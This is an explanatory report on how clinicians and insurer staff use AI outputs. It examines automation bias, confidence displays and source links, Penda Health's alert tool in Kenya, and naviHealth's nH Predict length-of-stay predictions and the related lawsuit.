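Most of the drafts that Biro and colleagues showed the physicians were sound, which may have made the physicians less watchful. The researchers write that "automation complacency increases with reliability". In their experiment, a physician who reviewed all 18 drafts encountered four errors. A doctor who reviews 40 drafts a day with an error rate of 1% would encounter one error every two or three days, and if she missed it, she might conclude that the tool made no errors.

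Checking a draft also takes as long when the draft is right as when it is wrong. If a doctor needs two minutes to reopen the chart and compare it with a draft, and this always exposes any error, she spends nine minutes checking for each error she finds when 4 in 18 drafts are faulty, and 200 minutes when 1 in 100 is. Checking every draft thoroughly would also use up much of the time the tool saves.

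Van Zyl cites reviews in which automation bias was more common when people had to decide quickly. Medical Economics lists workload and mental fatigue among the possible reasons for the missed errors. Neither Qazi and colleagues nor Biro and colleagues compared rushed doctors with doctors who had plenty of time, so their results cannot show how many errors extra time would prevent.

A doctor can't tell from an AI draft's fluency whether it contains a mistake, and reading the draft first also shapes what she expects to find in the evidence. If the draft attributes a child's vomiting to a stomach virus, she may read the mother's message as describing one and pay less attention to the signs of diabetes. She might have thought of diabetes herself if she had read the message first.

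Clinicians who change their minds after seeing AI output are not always showing automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms. Some changed the BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, it rose mainly because they trusted the AI, not because they had found anything new in the image.

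### How many errors survive review

The number of errors that reach patients depends on how often the AI makes them and how often reviewers miss them:

Share of drafts sent with an error = share of drafts with an error × share of those errors missed

In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 4 of 18 drafts (22.2%) contained an error and the physicians missed 66.6% of the errors on average:

0.222 × 0.666 ≈ 0.148

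Review reduced the share of faulty messages from about 22 in 100 to about 15 in 100. The researchers chose how many errors to plant, so these figures do not estimate how often real messages are faulty.

A more accurate tool can reduce the total number of errors even if it makes reviewers less vigilant. In the table below, the first row comes from the experiment and the others are invented.

| Situation | Drafts with an error | Errors missed | Drafts sent with an error |
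|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues' experiment | 22.2% | 66.6% | 14.8% |
| Slightly better tool, less careful review | 18% | 90% | 16.2% |
| Much better tool, less careful review | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Much better tool, no review | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The slightly better tool makes the outcome worse because the reviewers' loss of vigilance outweighs the gain in accuracy. The much better tool improves the outcome even if reviewers approve everything, because at most 5% of the messages can contain an AI error, well below the original 14.8%.

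In the third row, however, reviewers catch an error in only 1 of every 200 drafts. Nearly all of the safety comes from the tool's accuracy, so a hospital that cited human review as its safeguard would get little protection from it and would need to measure the tool's errors directly.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A tool could make fewer errors overall but more dangerous ones, or make the kind that doctors are worst at spotting. A full comparison would also count the errors doctors make when they write replies without AI drafts.

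Missed errors also lower the error rates that hospitals collect from their own staff. In the Stanford pilot of discharge summaries, doctors reported hallucinations in 2 of 100 rated summaries. If they noticed only a third of the affected summaries, about the same share of errors that physicians noticed in the message experiment, the true number would be 6. The Stanford doctors may have noticed more than a third, because they knew their patients and were giving feedback on quality.

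Breast screening provides evidence that overall results can improve with AI. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 participants that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). Some radiologists may well have followed wrong AI output, but any harm from this did not cancel out the benefit.

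That result may not apply to AI summaries. The radiologists could see the mammogram itself, and the researchers could count the cancers that appeared later. A doctor who reads a chart summary may never open the original notes, and few hospitals check afterwards what the summary left out.

Relying on a good tool may also weaken the skills doctors need to catch its errors. In a study cited by Sánchez, doctors who had routinely used AI in colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations without AI, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI could have caused the drop.

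### Relying too little on AI

If an experiment counts only how often doctors follow planted errors, doctors who ignore AI altogether will score best, even though they also miss its correct suggestions. For example, a patient may get the wrong treatment if software correctly suggests that her breathlessness could be heart failure and her doctor dismisses the idea because he distrusts computers.

A trial published in 2024 is often cited as evidence that physicians rely too little on AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Sánchez, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the physicians would have scored much higher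 by copying its answers.

The doctors may have read good advice and rejected it, but they may instead have asked GPT-4 narrower questions than the researchers did, or used it only to confirm what they already thought. Later studies suggest that training can help. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk on four studies of physicians and language models, reports significant gains in diagnostic accuracy but says physicians remained vulnerable when the model was wrong. Training doctors to use AI more effectively may therefore not teach them to spot its mistakes.

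Another explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. A separate Medical Economics article reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found this tendency and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. An insurer or hospital could use such findings to argue that staff should follow the software more often, but that would help only where the software is more accurate than the staff.

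Doctors in live clinics seem to rely on drafted replies less than the physicians in the message experiment did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they used. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. Doctors may have distrusted these drafts for good reason. We cannot tell from their edits how many errors they missed, because a doctor can shorten a reply or soften its tone without checking the facts.

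A randomised trial in real clinics also found no sign that doctors were copying AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. A computer program could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. But the researchers did not plant errors, so they could not measure how doctors respond to specific wrong advice. If the chatbot had no influence on doctors' decisions, it could not have improved their diagnoses either.

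## Do confidence displays, explanations and source links improve decisions?

There is little evidence that confidence displays, explanations and source links improve decisions. Researchers have tested one design, coloured alerts, in large studies of real patient care. Doctors who read the clinicians' notes judged that clinicians who saw the alerts made fewer errors, but those clinicians' patients did not do measurably better. Most of the evidence on the other designs comes from small pilots and online experiments, some of them with members of the public, who lack the training to check a medical answer.

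Each design should make the reader question unreliable statements before acting on them. In Mrs Doyle's discharge summary, "possible pulmonary embolism, scan pending" became "recovery complicated by pulmonary embolism", although the scan showed no clot. The table gives examples of how each design might handle her case.

| Design | What the reader would see | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | "Possible pulmonary embolism" | A doubtful statement that reads as fact |
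| Percentage | "Pulmonary embolism (55% confidence)" | An answer that is likely to be wrong |
| Coloured urgency level | A red alert: "No scan result supports this diagnosis" | A serious mistake that is about to take effect |
| Highlighting | The word "embolism" shaded red | A doubtful detail in a mostly sound text |
| Explanation | "Based on breathlessness and a higher anticoagulant dose" | A conclusion that rests on a bad reason |
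| Source link | A link to the doctor's note | A statement that the record does not support |
| Withheld answer | "Not enough information to say whether she had a clot" | A guess |
| Judgement first | An empty box for the doctor's own diagnosis | A wrong answer that she would otherwise accept without thinking |

### Hedged wording and percentages

A hedge such as "possible" is quick to read, but it fails if the model leaves it out, if the reader understands it differently from the writer, or if hedges are so common that readers stop noticing them. A percentage is just as quick to read and less ambiguous, but it may be wrong, and the reader may not know which statement it applies to.

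Members of the public do respond to hedged wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 American adults language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' own token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

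The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident in the answers when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them recognise wrong answers. A detailed AI summary might likewise seem more reliable than a short one because of its length.

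Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by analyzing only the responses in which the two happened to match. In this subset, participants judged the models' accuracy better, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Nobody in the experiment used a system that adjusted its wording to its confidence. In all the exam-question experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

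Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who cannot find a better one. Doctors might benefit more from the same expression of doubt, because they can often find a better answer by ordering a scan or reading the patient's notes.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested confidence percentages on 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked alone for the first ten images, then received suggestions from software that was right 81% of the time. In later rounds, the software also showed the probability of each diagnosis and the suspected location of the tumour.

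When the highest probability the software showed was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when it showed no probability. This is how a confidence display should work. Probabilities of 90% or more had no clear effect on trust (p = 0.169), although according to the paper's abstract, high confidence "substantially increased trust".

The paper also concludes that high confidence made the clinicians rely too much on the software and diagnose less accurately. The figures behind this conclusion are inconsistent. The results table reports a 1.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy for high-confidence images as significant (p = 0.020), but an 8.7-point drop for low-confidence images as far from significant (p = 0.675). For every other outcome in the table, the estimates for high- and low-confidence images are about equally precise, and they would be here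 too if two of the entries had been swapped.

If the p-values are swapped, accuracy fell on the low-confidence images, which may have been harder. If the drops are swapped instead, high confidence did much more harm than the paper reports. All the clinicians completed the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results. The experiment suggests that low confidence percentages make clinicians more cautious, but it cannot show whether showing percentages improves or worsens their diagnoses.

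### Highlighting doubtful passages

A single confidence percentage does not show which parts of a long answer are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing doubt about individual parts helps. The participants were 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees and none in medical jobs, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an AI answer, and four of the eight AI answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the AI answer or search the web.

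A quarter of the participants saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

| Where the display showed doubt | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
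| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed the accuracy of participants' answers. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (89%, against 83% when no uncertainty was shown) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). This may be because a few red words make the rest of the text look already checked. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

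The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking but did not increase agreement with the AI. Participants who saw it clicked source links for an estimated 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% among those who saw no sign of doubt. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because one of the paper's margins of error for link clicks extends above 100%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram as a substitute for checking. The percentage for the whole answer lowered participants' confidence in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or checked its sources.

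The displays differed in their source as well as their level of detail, since the percentages came from asking the model how confident it was and the shading came from token probabilities. The researchers did not check how well any of these figures matched the model's accuracy. A better signal might have worked better, and clinicians might have used the same signals differently. But the results are a good reason to test highlighting on clinicians before building it into a record system, because highlighting could make them check less.

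### Explanations

An explanation should let the reader reject a conclusion that rests on a bad reason, but it takes longer to read than a percentage and can be persuasive even when the conclusion is wrong. Suppose the software diagnoses a clot in Mrs Doyle and gives her breathlessness and her higher dose of anticoagulant as the reasons. Both are in her notes, but her doctor raised the dose only because he suspected a clot, so the dose is not independent evidence of one. A busy reader could easily miss this and be more convinced than if the software had given no reasons.

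In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023), explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. In the ultrasound experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, the system marked the suspected location of the tumour, which clinicians could check against the image. Clinicians reported more stress in the round that introduced these marks than in the round with bare suggestions, but no significant change in mental effort. The paper does not include results on whether the marks made diagnoses more accurate.

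### Links to the record

A source link can expose a hallucination because it leads from a statement in the summary to a note the reader can check. If the summary says that Mrs Doyle had a fever, the reader can open the linked note and see that it does not mention one. A link would also show that the summary left out the doubt about her clot, because the linked note says "possible" and "scan pending".

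Source links are attached to statements, so information missing from the summary has no link. If the summary leaves out an abnormal kidney test, a reader could open every link, confirm every sentence and still not learn about the test. No link leads to the negative scan report either, because the software never passed the report to the model. A reader who opens the doctor's note may look for the scan, but only because the note mentions it.

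Software could also list the notes and results that no sentence in the summary cites. The list would include the negative scan, but also most of the record, because a summary is supposed to leave most of it out. Someone would have to decide which of the uncited documents matter.

Links also take time to follow. If opening and reading each source takes 15 seconds, checking all 40 sentences of Mrs Doyle's summary takes 10 minutes, about as long as doctors in the Stanford pilot spent on a discharge summary before they had AI drafts. Most readers will therefore check only a few links, and some may assume that a sentence with a link must be right. A link can also lead to a real note that does not support the sentence.

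There is little evidence on whether links help clinicians catch errors. Physicians reviewed charts faster in the heart-failure pilot, but this does not show that they noticed more hallucinations, and the Stanford pilot had no comparison group that worked without citations. In a study of members of the public, Villavicencio and colleagues found that broken or irrelevant links alerted some participants to the AI's mistakes.

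### Withholding an answer

Software can withhold an answer when its confidence is low. In the earlier example of 200 diagnoses, withholding the 80 less confident answers would raise the accuracy of those shown from 70% to 80%. The doctor would avoid 36 wrong suggestions but lose 44 right ones, and she would have to diagnose those 80 patients without help. She would still see 24 wrong answers, and she might trust them more because she knows the software withholds doubtful ones.

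Withholding makes more sense for a single diagnosis than for a summary. If a summary left out every doubtful statement, the rehabilitation facility would not learn about the possible clot. It would be safer to state that a doctor had suspected a clot and that the summary contained no scan result. None of the clinical studies discussed in this section tested withholding on its own.

### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

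A doctor who records her own diagnosis before seeing the software's suggestion can compare the two. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced overreliance on AI. They describe it as a study of clinicians, but the participants were members of the public.

Karraz and Shahin argue that having doctors record their own judgement before seeing the software's recommendation cannot help when the software wrongly finds nothing, because no recommendation prompts them to do so. That is true only if doctors record a judgement solely for the patients the software flags. A radiologist who reads every X-ray before seeing any AI result has also looked for the nodules that the software misses. However, reading every image in full gives up much of the time that the software could save.

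The drawback is even greater for summaries, because a doctor has to read Mrs Doyle's chart to form her own view of what is in it, and the summary is meant to spare her that work. The method is therefore better suited to recommendations.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria draft a care plan for each patient before receiving feedback from a language model, and the workers could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing which had involved AI, which is a stronger check than reading notes afterwards. However, the study compared plans made with and without AI feedback, so it was not designed to show whether drafting a plan first works better than seeing the advice first.

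### Coloured alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years followed by a one-year supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o each time an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescriptions.

A green tick means the model flagged no problems. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert marks a safety-critical problem in a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, although she can leave her decision unchanged. She enters her diagnosis before seeing the tool's feedback, so the results cannot separate the effect of the coloured alerts from the effect of making a judgement first.

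*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool in 15 of the clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

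During the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These results imply that the tool reduced diagnostic errors from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Even with the tool, raters found fault with the treatment in about half of the visits.

The raters could judge only what the clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes instead of better care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, which depend heavily on what the clinician writes down. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected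 the raters and employed seven of the authors.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Penda would need to use the tool in about 14 visits to avoid one treatment error, or roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time. Using the tool in those visits would also prevent some errors in diagnosis and testing.

Penda called patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not respond.

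*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later trial at all 16 clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was whether a patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, according to the medical news site ReachMD. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and the difference in outcomes was not statistically significant. However, reviewers who did not know which officers had the tool found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group, according to epocrates. ReachMD also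 reports lower antibiotic-related costs in that group.

The trial does not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. If the groups were equal in size and each patient's outcome was independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.6 percentage points, so the tool might prevent up to 4 treatment failures per 1,000 patients or cause up to 8. The true margin is probably wider because patients who saw the same officer likely received similar care.

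Two weeks may also be too short for some benefits to appear. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Missing such a condition might not cause a treatment failure within 14 days. But a single case cannot show how often the tool helps, and the trial found no sign of an overall benefit to patients.

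### Is a poorly calibrated signal worse than none?

Even a badly calibrated confidence score can help a doctor decide what to check first, as long as it is lower for errors than for correct statements.

Penda's colours had some of this value. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final colour for each part of a visit with the raters' verdict. For clinicians without the tool, they used the colours it would have shown.

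| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours distinguished better diagnoses and treatments from worse ones, but did not show whether the clinician had chosen the right tests. Even for treatment, raters found errors in a third of the visits that ended in green, so a clinician who takes a green tick as confirmation will often be wrong. Penda added the tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case a yellow or red alert was still to come. The tick saves time, but it also offers the kind of reassurance that Karraz and Shahin warn about.

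Even an informative signal can do harm if it reduces checking. Suppose a nurse has time to check 20 of the 40 sentences in a summary. If she chooses them at random, she will check half of the false ones on average. Software then highlights 10 sentences that include 40% of the false ones, compared with an average of 25% for a random 10. If she now checks only those 10, she catches 40% of the errors instead of 50%. If she also checks another 10 at random, she catches 60% on average.

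The objection is therefore right in two situations. A signal is worse than none if it directs readers away from the errors, or if it leads them to check less and they miss more errors than it helps them catch. People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked less, which suggests that the second risk is real, at least for the public. A hospital that tests a confidence display should measure how much its staff check the system's output, as well as how well the display matches the system's accuracy.

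### Do clinicians ignore frequent warnings?

In the first month of the study by Korom and colleagues, AI Consult raised a red alert in about 45% of visits to Penda's clinicians. Clinicians who could see the alerts left at least one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, and the share was similar among clinicians who could not see them. The tool had no clear effect on diagnostic or treatment errors that month.

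The tool caused part of the problem. In early tests, it raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians at a busy clinic could not realistically fill. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. After launch, the system slowed under heavy use, so advice arrived too late. Penda relaxed the threshold for history-taking, fixed the alert loop and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

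Penda also had colleagues coach the clinicians, and managers showed each clinician how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians can respond to frequent warnings, but at Penda this took redesign and management as well as software. The reduction in errors may partly reflect the coaching, which clinicians without the tool did not receive. A hospital that installed similar alerts without coaching might see less benefit.

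Pressuring clinicians to clear alerts is risky because some alerts are wrong. Raters found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If managers treat every unresolved alert as a failure, clinicians may follow bad advice or reword their notes until the alert disappears. The share of visits with any red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes, but clinicians may also have been learning to word their notes in ways that avoided alerts.

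Ignoring a correct alert can be far more serious. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. The researchers could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts did not always appear on screen at that stage and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. Without such a record, a hospital cannot tell whether to fix its software or retrain its staff.

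## How did an insurer's care coordinators use predicted lengths of stay?

Care coordinators at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, used predicted lengths of stay to plan discharges and to decide when to review a patient's coverage, according to the company. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that naviHealth also told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. Patients and their families allege in a lawsuit that the predictions replaced doctors' decisions. The court has not yet ruled on that claim.

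The tool, nH Predict, covers stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. In July 2019, naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans. If Mrs Doyle belonged to one of these plans, the "16 days" that her care coordinator sees could come from nH Predict.

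### What the tool predicts

The most detailed public description of nH Predict is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which the company filed in February to resist demands for documents. According to the company, the tool estimates how much function patients will regain, how intensive their therapy will be, how long they will stay, whether they may have to return to hospital and how much help they will need afterwards. It also shows where similar patients went after discharge.

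The company's description says the model uses data only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, but it does not list the patient details that go into the tool. The tool compares a new patient with those in a database. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts the database at about six million patients.

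A record of past stays shows when patients left, which may not be when they were ready to leave. Some go home early because they dislike the facility, and others because their insurer stops paying. If the data include many stays that insurers cut short, the model will predict short stays for similar patients. Outsiders cannot tell how much this affects nH Predict, because the company has not published the data.

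### What a single number hides

Suppose ten past patients resembled Mrs Doyle and stayed for 7, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 21, 26 and 30 days. The average is 16 days, so a tool that predicted 16 for all of them would be exactly right on average, even though none of them stayed for 16 days. Four stayed longer, by a total of 30 days, and one of them needed nearly twice the predicted time.

The figure of 16 days alone doesn't show this spread. If the screen also showed that six of the ten stayed between 10 and 21 days, a care coordinator would know that a patient still in therapy on day 18 isn't unusual. The company's description mentions an estimated length of stay but no range.

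Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters who investigated naviHealth, described a patient named Walter for whom the tool had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. An average can have a decimal place without being a precise forecast for any one patient, but a reader could easily take the decimal as a sign of precision.

### From a prediction to the end of coverage

UnitedHealth Group describes the steps after a patient enters a nursing facility as follows:

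1. A care coordinator uses the prediction to prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment.
2. She also uses it to help set the date of the next review, although the company says that she makes the final choice of date using her clinical judgement.
3. On that date, she collects records from the facility. She can approve more days or refer the case to a medical director, but she cannot deny coverage.
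4. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records and decides whether coverage continues.
5. If coverage is ending, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. She receives a detailed explanation only if she appeals.

Medicare's criteria require, among other things, that the patient needs skilled care every day and that, in practice, only a nursing facility can provide it. They do not refer to a typical stay. A prediction of 16 days, based on when similar patients went home, does not show whether Mrs Doyle meets either requirement.

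UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors make these decisions without relying on nH Predict. Even if that is true, the prediction can influence which cases reach them and when. Suppose the coordinator schedules Mrs Doyle's review for day 16, when her therapists want five more days. The coordinator has to approve the extra days or refer the case, and a referral could end in denial. If she had scheduled the review for day 21, Mrs Doyle might have finished her therapy before it took place. Reviews have to happen at some point, and the company points out that Medicare itself requires periodic assessments, but basing the review date on the prediction allows the prediction to affect coverage.

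The company reports about 2,000 care coordinators and about 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators for each director. About 1,500 of the coordinators review continuing stays, and 460 handle prior authorization. The company does not say how many cases each director decides or how long a decision takes, so the ratio cannot show whether directors have time to study each patient's records.

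STAT's reporting conflicts with the company's account of the medical directors. In Walter's case, Ross and Herman found that naviHealth's assessments of whether she met the coverage requirements repeatedly referred to the prediction. Two days before her payment denial, a medical director cited the 16.6 days when he asserted that she had recovered enough that she no longer qualified. He may also have weighed her therapy notes, so the citation does not prove that the prediction decided the case, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that predictions play no part in denials.

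Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, another of naviHealth's clients, so her case is not direct evidence about UnitedHealth's members. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) summarises a broader finding from the series, that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time.

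UnitedHealth Group states that medical directors have "never" relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization. For continuing stays, it says in the present tense that they decide without relying on the tool. The difference may be only a matter of drafting, but a statement about current practice does not establish what happened in the plaintiffs' cases, which date from 2022 to March 2024.

### The 1% target

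STAT obtained internal documents about how closely stays had to match the predictions. According to an Ars Technica article on the findings, copied in the AI Incident Database, the target was within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Staff who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. A former case manager named Lynch told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork. According to the reporters' summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told them the algorithm was merely a guide. The company's February account of coordinators' work does not mention a target.

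For one patient, a margin of 1% is tiny:

20 days × 1% = 0.2 days = 4.8 hours

For Mrs Doyle's predicted stay of 16 days, the margin is less than four hours. If the insurer pays by the day, a patient whose predicted stay is under 100 days meets the target only by leaving on exactly the predicted day.

However, the STAT reporters call it an "overall target", which suggests that naviHealth measured it across many patients. A coordinator could then balance long stays against short ones. Suppose she has 20 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 400 days in total. The target lets her be over or under by 4 days. If one patient needs 10 extra days, she can meet the target only if the other 19 patients' stays total at least 6 days less than predicted.

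Chance alone would also make the target hard to meet. Suppose that a coordinator handles 100 patients a year, that the predictions average 20 days and are right on average, and that individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 8 days. If the stays are independent, the average over 100 patients has a standard deviation of:

8 ÷ √100 = 0.8 days

The 1% target allows only 0.2 days either way. A coordinator who let all her patients stay as long as they needed would have about a 20% chance of meeting it in a given year. With the earlier 3% target, her chance would be about 55%. She would need roughly 6,100 patients to have a 95% chance of meeting the 1% target without influencing how long anyone stayed. Random variation would matter much less if naviHealth applied the target to the whole company, but STAT's account of discipline and dismissal suggests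 that it held individual employees to the target.

A target can turn a forecast into a rule. A forecast of 16 days describes what usually happens to similar patients, and a coordinator who sees Mrs Doyle struggling on the stairs can conclude that Mrs Doyle is an exception. Once a coordinator's job depends on matching the forecast, each exception counts against her, so she may bring a review forward or refer a case she would otherwise have approved. Automation bias may also push her to follow the forecast, but the target is enough to explain her behaviour. Showing her a range instead of a single date would not help much, because she would still have to meet the prediction even if she doubted it.

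There is a reasonable case for working towards a discharge date. Early planning prevents the delays that sometimes occur because nobody has ordered a walking frame or arranged help at home. The company also argues that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. But a target based on total days does not distinguish a day lost to poor planning from a day of therapy that the patient needs.

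Using the prediction as a target also makes the tool harder to evaluate. If staff work to end stays on the predicted date, actual stays will closely match the predictions even when the predictions are poor. The company could then present the match as evidence of accuracy.

### What the Senate investigation found

The main official investigation is *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, UnitedHealthcare, denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022.

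In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, restated the findings in a letter to UnitedHealthcare. The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities alone was 12.6% in 2022, having more than doubled in the two years after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020. The senators are more cautious than STAT about the pressure to follow predictions, writing that the investigation documented ways in which employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations.

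These official findings about denials do not show that nH Predict caused the rise. They concern requests to enter a facility, whereas the lawsuit centres on patients already in one. UnitedHealth Group says care coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023, which does not rule out that they used it for some part of those reviews in 2020 to 2022. The figures also lack a clean baseline from before the tool arrived, because naviHealth had started working for UnitedHealthcare six months before 2020 began. UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other automation during the same years. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare criteria that require closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

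High denial rates also occur where the company says it doesn't use nH Predict. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities.

### The alleged 90% error rate

The lawsuit is the source of the claim, now common online, that UnitedHealth denied care with an AI that was wrong 90% of the time. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both figures are correct, they do not mean that the tool was wrong 90% of the time.

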